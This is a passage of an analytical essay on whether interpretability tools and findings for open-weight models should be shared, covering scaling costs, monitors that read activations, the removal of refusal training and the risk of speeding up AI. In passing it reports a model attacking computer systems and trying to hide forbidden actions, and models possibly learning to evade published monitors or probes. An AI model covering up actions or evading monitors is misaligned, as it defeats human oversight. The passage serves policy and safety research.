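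A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the ratio between closed and open models is

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If their progress became twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

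A few months is a short delay for research on mechanisms, and many studies take longer than that to complete. A bigger problem is that researchers often study old models. Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench in 2026 but built it on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for four models, one of which is the same Llama. The models that outsiders understand best can be two years behind the frontier.

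Even a lag of a few months can matter if a property appears suddenly. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A study showing that an open model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour could therefore be correct and still give false reassurance about Mythos 5.2. If the lag holds, open models will gain the same ability within months and outsiders can repeat the study, but by then the most capable models will have advanced again.

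### What it takes to study a very large model

The largest open-weight models are far bigger than most of those with public interpretability tools. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

| Model with public tools | Weights | Tools | Kimi K3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | SAEs for every layer, in Gemma Scope 2 | 104 |
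| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | An SAE for one layer, and an NLA | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two SAEs | 4 |

Goodfire trained the two SAEs for R1, one on general reasoning problems and one on mathematics. In February 2026 it described how it had since collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model with a trillion weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is a useful guide to what such work requires.

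The goal was an SAE for a single layer. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but larger models draw finer distinctions, so Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens, or about half of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, this would take

3,000,000,000 / 100 = 30,000,000 seconds ≈ 347 days

Goodfire instead modified SGLang, a free program that companies use to serve models to many customers at once. SGLang is fast partly because it merges unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into chunks and spreads the model over eight chips. Each of these makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which word. Goodfire's solution had four parts:

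1. It prepared all the texts in advance. A model can process the tokens of an existing text together, but has to generate new text one token at a time.
2. It copied the activations at a point in the layer where the eight chips had already combined their results, so every copy was complete.
3. It put each copy in spare memory on the chip and let a separate process move it to disk, so the model never had to wait.
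4. It sorted the activations back into their original texts and positions before saving them.

Each eight-chip machine then handled 14,000 tokens a second. With ten machines, the job took

3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 6 hours

and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. Goodfire trained an SAE on the data and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning while the model was producing it.

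Goodfire doesn't give a price for the collection, but eighty chips running for six hours is 480 chip-hours. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's training bill, that would cost roughly $1,000. A university group could rent one machine instead of ten and finish in two and a half days for the same money. Many groups could afford that even if suitable chips cost several times as much.

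The collection is only a small part of the cost, though. The estimate leaves out training the SAE, labelling its features, failed attempts, and the salaries of engineers who can modify a program like SGLang. It also covers only one of 61 layers. Saving every layer would take about 2 petabytes, and each layer would need its own SAE. A well-organised group outside a company could probably study one layer of a trillion-weight model, but covering the whole model, as Google did for Gemma, still seems to require a large company or a government.

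### Why experts are harder to trace

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, like many of the largest open-weight models. Each layer of an ordinary model has one MLP, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer then adds up their results:

output = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + … + g_kE_k(h)

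Here h is the activation, E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g_k are the shares that the router gives them. In Kimi K2 Thinking, the router chooses 8 of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. This saves a lot of computing power because most of the model is unused for any given token.

One difficulty is that each expert receives little data. If the router spread its choices evenly, each expert would process 8/384 of the tokens, or about 2%, which is about 62 million of Goodfire's 3 billion. A researcher imitating the experts individually would need 48 times as much text to give each one as many examples as an ordinary MLP gets.

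The router causes a different problem for circuit tracing, which estimates the effect of one feature on another by calculating the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a router picks only the highest-scoring expert, and expert A scores 0.51 and expert B 0.49. A tiny change leaves A in place, so the calculation covers only A. A slightly larger change would replace A with B, and the output could change sharply. Researchers can hold the router's choice fixed, as they already do with attention, but then the resulting graph can't show why the router chose A.

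Goodfire avoided both problems by reading the activations after the layer had added the experts' results together. That is enough to find features and steer with them, but it doesn't show which experts produced a feature or how.

### Failures that are hard to notice

Cheaper computing would not make interpretability methods reliable. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. They also warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

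The underlying difficulty is that a tool can fail without the researcher noticing. If a probe for deception finds nothing, the researcher can't tell from this result whether the model is honest or represents deception in a way the probe can't detect.

An invented example shows why this matters for moving from open models to frontier ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden bad habit, and that a tool finds such habits 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the habit is there falls to

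(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

But if the 90% comes from tests on an open model and the tool catches only 30% of such habits in a frontier model, the chance is still about 15%. A researcher who assumed the 90% rate applied to the frontier model would be far too confident. Anyone can measure a tool's success rate on an open model by planting habits in it, as AuditBench did. Finding the rate for Claude would require similar tests on Claude.

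Another weakness is that researchers often study an approximation of the model, such as an SAE or a replacement model for circuit tracing, and a neat explanation of the approximation may be wrong about the model itself. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost when a language model's later layers receive a reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time instead of the real activation. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

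Bushnaq argued that most papers hid this by reporting the damage on a linear scale. The measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest shrinks slowly as training compute C increases. Suppose that the avoidable part is proportional to C^(−0.15), which is close to published estimates, and that a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. If inserting an SAE raises the loss to 2.3, that looks like a modest 15% increase. But the avoidable part has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, which is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of

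2^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 100

Neel Nanda replied that the claim seemed true, though the right curve for a given model is hard to find, and that SAEs could be useful anyway. His last point seems fair, since a poor reconstruction can still contain a correct clue. SAEs have also changed since 2024, but they may be unnecessary for some practical tasks. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire's researchers discussed why SAE features are sometimes worse at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data than simple classifiers trained on raw activations.

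### Findings that did and did not carry over

Barez and colleagues list universality, the idea that different models learn similar features, among the field's core hypotheses. The evidence for it is mixed, but it is enough to show that research on one model can help researchers understand another.

Several methods have transferred well between models. Anthropic's early SAE work in 2023 used a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and researchers now use the same basic technique to find features for steering a model with a trillion weights. Researchers used the Jacobian lens to find unwritten words in Qwen as well as in Claude, although tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed. Some findings about behaviour have carried over too. Ahsan and colleagues found in Olmo the same kind of bias about patients' sex that earlier researchers had found in GPT-4, and Mo and colleagues traced the shortcut with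 drug names to similar layers in Olmo and Qwen.

The well-known finding that single neurons are mostly unreadable may not hold for larger models. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for how easily a person could explain it, and OpenAI researchers could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. Results like these were part of why researchers built SAEs. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K3.

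Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Part of the change comes from better tools rather than from differences between old and new models. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which benefits commercially if models turn out to be easy to read.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations inside the experts for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

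If the result holds up, researchers can study the neurons of even very large models directly, without first training an auxiliary network. But Bushnaq's warning about loss applies here too. In the example above, a 2.9% rise would take the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. So the neurons that Tigges and colleagues switched off may contribute more than one would expect from such a small percentage.

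Nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows whether those models' neurons are as readable as those of open models. testingthewaters (2026) complains about this in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but still expects at least some of Goodfire's work to transfer. That is a reasonable guess for models with a similar design. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could settle the question by running the published tests on their own models and reporting the results, without releasing any weights.

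The second step of the argument therefore holds better for methods and broad patterns than for particular circuits or numbers.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain a model's mechanisms in full, by splitting the model into understandable parts and describing how they work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proven difficult. Turning activations into text is going better and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

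Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring whether the solutions work.

This weakens one version of the case for openness. Some supporters hope that a large community with access to the weights will eventually work out everything a model does. Anthropic's team has had money, many specialists and full access to frontier models, and it no longer makes that complete understanding its main goal. Outsiders with fewer chips are unlikely to achieve it soon, unless Cammarata is right that neurons are much easier to interpret than people thought.

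The reasons for the change still support white-box access. Lindsey argues that capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who can see only the text will miss more. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If open models develop in the same way, their users will also need tools that read activations.

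The change does affect which tools are most worth sharing. Probes, lenses and NLAs are more useful for monitoring than a complete set of SAEs, and some are cheap enough for small groups to build. Test models with planted faults would help everyone measure how often such tools fail. Anthropic has continued to publish monitoring tools since it released the NLAs. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) used *Circuits Updates* to announce the code for an improved Jacobian lens, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

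Some of the new work will be harder for outsiders to take part in. Lindsey's team now investigates incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was computing when it acted, which requires access to that model's activations. Outsiders can improve the tools on Qwen, but they need Anthropic's permission to use them on Claude.

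## The objection that published interpretability tools help people misuse models

Tools that help a researcher understand a safeguard can also help someone else break it. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. This training works by adjusting the weights, so anyone who downloads the model and understands the adjustment may be able to undo it. The objection to publishing interpretability tools runs as follows:

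1. Knowing where a safeguard sits in a model's internals helps someone defeat it.
2. Published tools and findings give that knowledge to people who want to misuse models.
3. Defenders cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.
4. Publishing interpretability tools and findings therefore does more harm than good.

These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Publication might help attackers but help defenders more, or it might only show attackers a new way to do something they could already do. The objection concerns only tools and findings, not the dangerous capabilities that weights may contain or the possibility that interpretability speeds up AI progress.

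### Dual use

Barez and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" and class attacks that exploit them as a current risk. An account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help people who have the model get around its refusals. Methods for correcting a model's false beliefs could also plant new ones. If a company monitors particular SAE features to detect misuse, people who know which ones could look for prompts that don't activate them.

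A company that runs the model on its own service can respond to such an attack by changing the monitor, but it can't change copies that others have downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on those copies as relatively easy to remove.

Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose restricting the research. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets outsiders repeat results and find faults that might otherwise stay hidden. Instead, they recommend responsible disclosure, in which researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing the details. They also recommend that developers combine several unrelated safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

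This position is less permissive than it first appears, because Barez and colleagues also say that researchers should sometimes not publish a detailed analysis at all, which is a restriction even if researchers impose it on themselves. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about which results to withhold.

### The supply of altered models

The first premise has some support from experience. People have used research on how models refuse requests to strip safety training from open-weight models.

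10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) indicates how many altered models there are. It covers models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates the accounts that alter models from those that compress and repost the results.

| | Altering models | Redistributing them |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| Accounts | At least 1,055 | At least 1,011 |
| Share of the largest accounts | 22 accounts made 31% | 3 accounts posted 52% |

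Redistribution is much more concentrated than production, since 61% of the producers published only one altered model. The copies are also hard to remove. One of the three largest redistributors has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies of its models remain in circulation.

These figures are approximate because they count repositories, not distinct models, and because an AI model sorted the repositories and no human checked its accuracy. They also measure the supply of altered models, not the harm done with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

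The totals show very little about interpretability because they include models altered by ordinary retraining, which requires no understanding of a model's internals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that retraining a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Even methods designed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after retraining on fewer than 100 examples, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). For 21% of the original altered models, 10a Labs found no sign of which method the producer had used.

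The timing gives a reason to worry more about easy-to-use programs than about papers. Producers posted about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025, when a program that automates the work appeared, and about 338 a month after that. Research on refusal had been public since 2024, so the jump followed the program and not the discovery. However, applications that use altered models had started to multiply faster in mid-2025, before the program existed. 10a Labs attributes this to easier ways of downloading and running the models. The extra models may therefore have had less effect than one would expect from their number.

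### What a misuser could do without the tool

The right comparison is between a world with the tool and a world without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already make possible. The same idea applies to an interpretability tool:

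marginal risk = risk with the tool − risk without the tool

To estimate added risk, Kapoor and colleagues recommend first naming a specific threat and the people behind it, then establishing how much risk and what defences already exist. An analyst can then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open-model misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The gaps in those studies don't mean that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had added considerable risk in one area, sexual images of real people made without their consent.

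One threat from interpretability tools is that someone could use them to make a language model that never refuses. Without the tools, this person could still retrain an open-weight model or download a copy that someone else has altered. Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a particular model that never refuses. An altered copy already online would satisfy 990 of them, and the other 10 want a variant that they could make only with a new tool. The tool's marginal effect is to help those 10 people, even if all 1,000 use it.

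Now suppose the developer had found a safeguard that survives retraining, so no altered copy existed. If the tool lets just one person defeat the safeguard and post an altered copy, all 1,000 people can use it, and the same tool now has a marginal effect of 1,000 people.

The objection is therefore fairly weak while ordinary retraining works so well. It would become much stronger if developers learned to build safeguards that withstand retraining, which Tse and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. A detailed map of such a safeguard would deserve more caution than another set of SAEs does today.

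Marginal risk is also easy to misuse as an argument. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations have no shared baseline, so a developer can make a release look safer by choosing a worse world to compare it with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a "slippery slope" if developers justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one, which nobody can withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that many small increases can amount to a large one. For example, if each of 20 tools makes misuse 3% easier than it was before, the total effect is

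1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81

so misuse becomes 81% easier, although no assessment of a single tool would have found more than a 3% increase.

### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, modeled when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, in response to a dispute about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of the model for fear of misuse, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay also drew comparisons with computer security. One of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

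In Shevlane and Dafoe's model, the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, whereas finished code helps people with less skill.

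The same two considerations apply to defenders, but three more affect how much they gain:

- how many additional people will look for a solution once they know about the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how difficult it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it

Software flaws do well on all of these. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting faults in AI systems, cites studies in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and led companies to release patches much sooner.

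The balance can be very different when no patch is available. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the lock systems of large buildings. Someone with an ordinary key could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks one building at a time. Locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly.

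Open-weight models are harder to repair than locks in one respect. Building owners want better locks, and users of a flawed web browser want the patch, because they are the potential victims. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse more often. The objection's third premise is therefore correct about attackers' copies but only partly correct about other copies, since a company that runs an open-weight model for its customers may well install a safer version. As Tse and colleagues point out, though, nothing guarantees that it will.

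### One finding worked through the model

Suppose a university team discovers how a popular open-weight model refuses requests. The team could publish only a paper, or also a program that lets people apply the finding without understanding it.

| Consideration | Paper | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' other options | Retraining, or copies that others have altered | The same, though the program may be quicker |
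| Attackers able to use it | Those who can turn a paper into working code | Many more |
| Defenders' other options | Possibly none, if nobody else has studied the question | Writing their own program from the paper |
| Help in finding a fix | Shows developers a weakness to correct in later models | Makes it easier to test new safeguards |
| Effect on attackers' existing copies | None | None |

The paper gives attackers little they don't already have and may teach developers something new. The program lets more people use the finding, while defenders with the right skills could manage without it. On these assumptions, the team should tell the developer and publish the paper, but the case for publishing the program is much weaker. The jump in altered models after an automated program appeared also supports this conclusion.

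Different assumptions could weaken the case for publishing. If the safeguard resisted retraining, even the paper could give attackers something new, and the team would need to be more careful. If the developer already knew about the weakness, publication would help defenders less.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also not let the team use two common excuses for publishing: that another group will soon publish the same result, and that the paper adds little to the existing literature. If every team reasoned this way, the field would publish everything. They suggest that researchers consider which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This conflicts with a strict marginal-risk analysis, in which both excuses would count. Their rule seems better for a long series of similar papers, whose small risks could add up. Retraining is still relevant under their rule, because attackers can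 already retrain models whatever the field decides to publish next.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security. That conclusion does not transfer directly to interpretability, because their main concern was AI that exploits social habits. For example, criminals might imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and the "patch" would be for people to stop trusting familiar voices. Their model also leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a negative result in it isn't enough to show that researchers should keep something secret.

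### The defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argues more optimistically, by analogy with biology, that most interpretability research favours defenders. Making a virus more dangerous to study it creates a threat before anyone has a defence, while a vaccine against a whole family of viruses provides protection without creating a new threat. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like the vaccine, because researchers can study existing models without having to build more dangerous ones.

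Hobbhahn gives several other reasons. Interpretability tools work on many kinds of model, and researchers can use them before a model is deployed. The tools help alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, as soon as they exist, whereas using an insight to build a more capable model takes further work. If the tools become fast enough, they might also detect dangerous mechanisms forming during training. Finally, Hobbhahn believes alignment probably requires a detailed understanding of models, while progress in capabilities does not.

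This argument addresses the threat of faster growth in AI capabilities, so some of its reasons don't apply to misuse. An attacker can act on a finding about refusal as quickly as a defender can, and a tool that works on many models is useful to both.

Hobbhahn's last reason applies best here. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can retrain it without understanding its internals, but a defender looking for a hidden trigger, as in the sleeper agents experiment, may have no good alternative to reading activations. If defenders need interpretability more than attackers do, sharing it should help defenders more. This depends on how well the tools work, though, and the AuditBench results suggest that defenders' current advantage may be small.

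Hobbhahn also concedes that understanding one specific phenomenon in detail may give defenders almost no advantage. An explanation of how one model refuses requests is one example, whereas general methods such as probes and SAEs more plausibly favour defence.

The benefits and harms also fall on different models. A monitor that reads activations protects the public only if whoever runs the model keeps it switched on, and people who download a model to misuse it can leave the monitor out. Anthropic can monitor Claude using a better probing method that researchers developed on Qwen, but published research on how Qwen refuses requests helps people misuse Qwen itself. Companies with closed models can therefore gain much of the protection from open interpretability research while bearing less of the risk.

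One commenter on Hobbhahn's post wanted researchers to keep their tools off the internet altogether, fearing that a future AI system would learn about the tools from its training data and work out how to deceive them. Barez and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models will learn to hide information from published methods. Hobbhahn's milder suggestion is that researchers can share some results with a small group instead of publishing them. Either form of secrecy hinders defenders, since outsiders could improve the Jacobian lens only because Anthropic had published it.

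### What disclosure looks like in practice

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch before publishing. This would work well for a weakness in a monitor that a company runs on its own service. Advance warning helps less with an open-weight model, but it still lets the developer change the next version and gives businesses that use the current one time to add other safeguards.

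The researcher also has to decide whom to warn. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that faults may carry over from one AI model to another, and proposes centres that pass reports on to everyone affected. Meta, for example, could sign up for all reports about Llama 3.3. But if a finding about refusal applied to Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a full warning would have to reach three developers and many businesses, so the finding would probably not stay secret for long.

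Many researchers who release interpretability tools say very little about misuse. A standard checklist for conference papers includes a question about safeguards for high-risk releases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) answers that its SAEs and code "pose no meaningful misuse risk", and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) answers that SAEs for small and medium-sized models have "no demonstrated dual-use risk". Both answers are probably right, because these papers are about measuring SAE quality. But neither paper compares what someone trying to misuse a model could do with and without the released files.

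Alibaba has tried to deal with misuse through conditions of use. In spring 2026 it released Qwen-Scope, 14 sets of SAEs for seven of its open-weight models. Alibaba Cloud promotes the tools as a way to control and improve models as well as to study them. The download page prohibits using them "to interfere with model capabilities" outside scientific research. It also bans using them to produce harmful content that violates "socialist core values", and says that violators automatically lose their authorisation. As Kapoor and colleagues observe, malicious users can easily ignore such restrictions. The people most likely to obey them are researchers at universities and companies, including any who want to study political censorship in Qwen as Cyberey and Evans did in DeepSeek's models.

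## The objection that open interpretability research speeds up AI development

Suppose a university team studies an open-weight model and discovers that half of its attention steps do almost nothing useful. Any AI company can now use the finding to build a stronger model for the same money. Even without any misuse, very capable AI may arrive a little sooner, leaving researchers less time to learn how to make it safe.

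The harm here comes from AI developers doing their ordinary work. They can apply the finding to their own private models, so they don't need the weights of the model the team studied. Open weights contribute indirectly, by letting many more people make such discoveries.

### The debate of 2023

The argument took shape in April 2023, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supports interpretability research, and guessed that it was not yet close to any insight that would greatly improve AI. But if the research succeeded, Soares expected researchers to find ways to make models much more capable before they understood them well enough to make them safe, and thought researchers should start working in private before that happened. They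 could form a network across organisations, whose members would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to advance AI. Soares also thought it much more important to stop publishing research that directly aims at stronger AI.

Later that month Marius Hobbhahn, who had argued the year before that interpretability favours defenders, took a more cautious view in a post with Lawrence Chan. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described three ways in which interpretability could advance capabilities:

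- It could directly reveal how to make a model more capable. They knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had done so.
- It could inspire someone else's design. Two recent papers had named Anthropic's work on "induction heads" as a core motivation.
- Its tools could show engineers sooner whether a round of training had worked.

They suspected that the more a tool helps alignment, the more it also helps capabilities. If so, there may have been few capability gains by 2023 only because the tools were still poor. But they thought that alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, and newcomers never see documents that circulate only among friends. They recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

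They printed signed opinions from five people, who disagreed. Lucius Bushnaq, among the most worried, thought that detecting deception properly would take enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding could well lead to massive improvements in capability. Stephen Casper said that techniques for making models more interpretable often make them perform worse, and that publishing these techniques might be especially important. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people choose to do than about what they publish, and opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpretability. A contributor who signed only as Richard favoured publishing almost everything.

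One commenter argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing is clearly good for relative progress. Another, James Payor, thought people overestimate the benefits of publishing, because developers keep using what they learn to build new and more complicated networks that nobody understands. Both could be right, because a new result adds proportionally more to a small field but also reaches many people who want stronger AI. The disagreement is about how much the result would help those people do things they couldn't already do.

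The best reply to Soares came from a commenter called 1a3orn, who expected progress in interpretability to come from software that thousands of people use, complain about and gradually improve, rather than from a single great insight. Secrecy would hinder that shared work more than it would hinder a single insight. Sharing the work openly would probably speed up AI, but 1a3orn preferred a world where AI was six months further ahead and everyone could look inside their models. Later events fit 1a3orn's expectation about software fairly well. For example, volunteers extended Anthropic's circuit-tracing library to models it hadn't supported.

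### A rule for deciding what to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan's weighing can be turned into an explicit rule. Let T_danger be the date when developers can build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and T_safe the date when they know how to make such AI safe. The margin is

M = T_danger − T_safe

A larger margin is better, and a negative one means that the dangerous AI comes first. If publishing a result brings T_safe forward by a days and T_danger forward by c days, the margin changes by a − c. But the researchers could also show the result only to a trusted group, which would bring the two dates forward by smaller amounts, a′ and c′. They should therefore publish widely if

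a − a′ > c − c′

In words, the extra help to safety from a wider audience must exceed the extra help to capabilities.

Suppose that sharing a result with a trusted group would bring safety forward by 8 days and danger by 1, while publishing it would bring safety forward by 20 days and danger by 6. Publishing then adds 12 days of safety progress and 5 days of danger, so the researchers should publish. But if there is also a 1% chance that someone turns the published result into a breakthrough that brings danger forward by five years, publishing adds another 18 days of danger on average. The total is then about 23 days of danger, which is more than the safety gain, so the researchers should not publish. Hobbhahn and Chan stress that a few findings have most of the impact, both good and harmful. A record of harmless publications is therefore poor evidence that a more important one will be harmless.

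Nobody can estimate these numbers well, so the rule is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. It leaves out whatever else people gain from better AI. It also leaves out that researchers can publish a private result later but can't withdraw a published one. When the two sides are close, this is a reason to start with the trusted group.

The balance of benefit and risk favours publishing tools for reading activations, such as probes and the Jacobian lens. These tools benefit greatly from a wide audience, because other people find their faults and try them on other models. Engineers can use them to check a model but seldom learn from them how to design a better one. Hobbhahn and Chan also considered detection methods such as probing less risky than most.

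When an explanation of how an architecture learns suggests a new design, an engineer can try it immediately, but the explanation's benefit to safety may take years of further work. If the explanation suggests a specific way to make training cheaper, the researchers should show it to a trusted group before publishing it. Most explanations don't suggest one. For example, an account of how one model stores drug names would be safe to publish.

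**A method for editing behaviour** is the hardest case, because making a model more honest also makes it a better product. Whether to publish depends on what developers can already do. If ordinary retraining gives nearly the same result, publication adds little to capabilities and the researchers should publish. If the method can teach a model new skills from far less data, they should be much more careful.

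In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and McKernon (2023) suggest that learning what an AI system values is safer than learning how it plans, because knowledge about planning could help improve its plans. They also worry more about explanations that AI systems can use than about explanations for people, because a system that understood itself could improve itself more easily. That distinction has become harder to maintain, since researchers now routinely have AI agents describe neurons and investigate other models.

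A trusted group is also harder to find than the rule assumes. Bushnaq pointed out in 2023 that organisations had little infrastructure for sharing research confidentially. When someone asked Payor how sharing within a "local cluster" would work, the answer was mostly to keep the work inside one research group. An independent researcher who studies a downloaded model may have no such group to join.

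### Has interpretability made models better?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) makes a strong case that interpretability research has sped up AI development. Potts, a Stanford researcher, was answering people who think the field is useless, so the essay unintentionally provides good evidence for Soares's worry.

The most relevant example is the induction head, a part of a model's attention step that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, an induction head looks back to the earlier "Ms", sees what followed it, and raises the score of "Okafor". Attention is good at this but expensive, because it compares every token with every other. For a text of n tokens the work grows roughly with n². State space models, a cheaper alternative, need work that grows roughly with n log n. For n = 8,192, ignoring constant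 factors, these come to

n² ≈ 67 million

n log₂ n ≈ 106,000

Early state space models were poor at recalling earlier tokens. Anthropic's work on induction heads helped other researchers see what was missing, and they designed H3, which recalls earlier tokens better. Potts credits the same work with helping to produce the later model BASED. This is a clear case of publication helping outsiders build better models, though neither H3 nor BASED displaced ordinary attention-based models.

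Potts's other examples include a leading image classifier from 2013, whose designers had studied what an earlier network's layers responded to, and "register tokens", which give image models spare room for internal calculations. Potts also counts improvements in how models keep track of word order, which helped them handle much longer texts. But this last example relies on a definition of interpretability so broad that it includes almost any careful study of how a model behaves. Shovelain and McKernon stretch the term even further when they cite Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that beat larger rivals because its designers had worked out how model size and training data should grow together. The designers trained many models and compared the results, which doesn't require looking inside any of them.

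More recent evidence comes from companies. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. Goodfire wants to make this kind of correction routine. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), it complains that developers now train a model, test it, adjust something and start again, at enormous cost. It wants to see what each training example would teach a model and keep only the useful part.

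Its illustration is a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

score_i = average over t of f_i(t) × (d_i · g_t)

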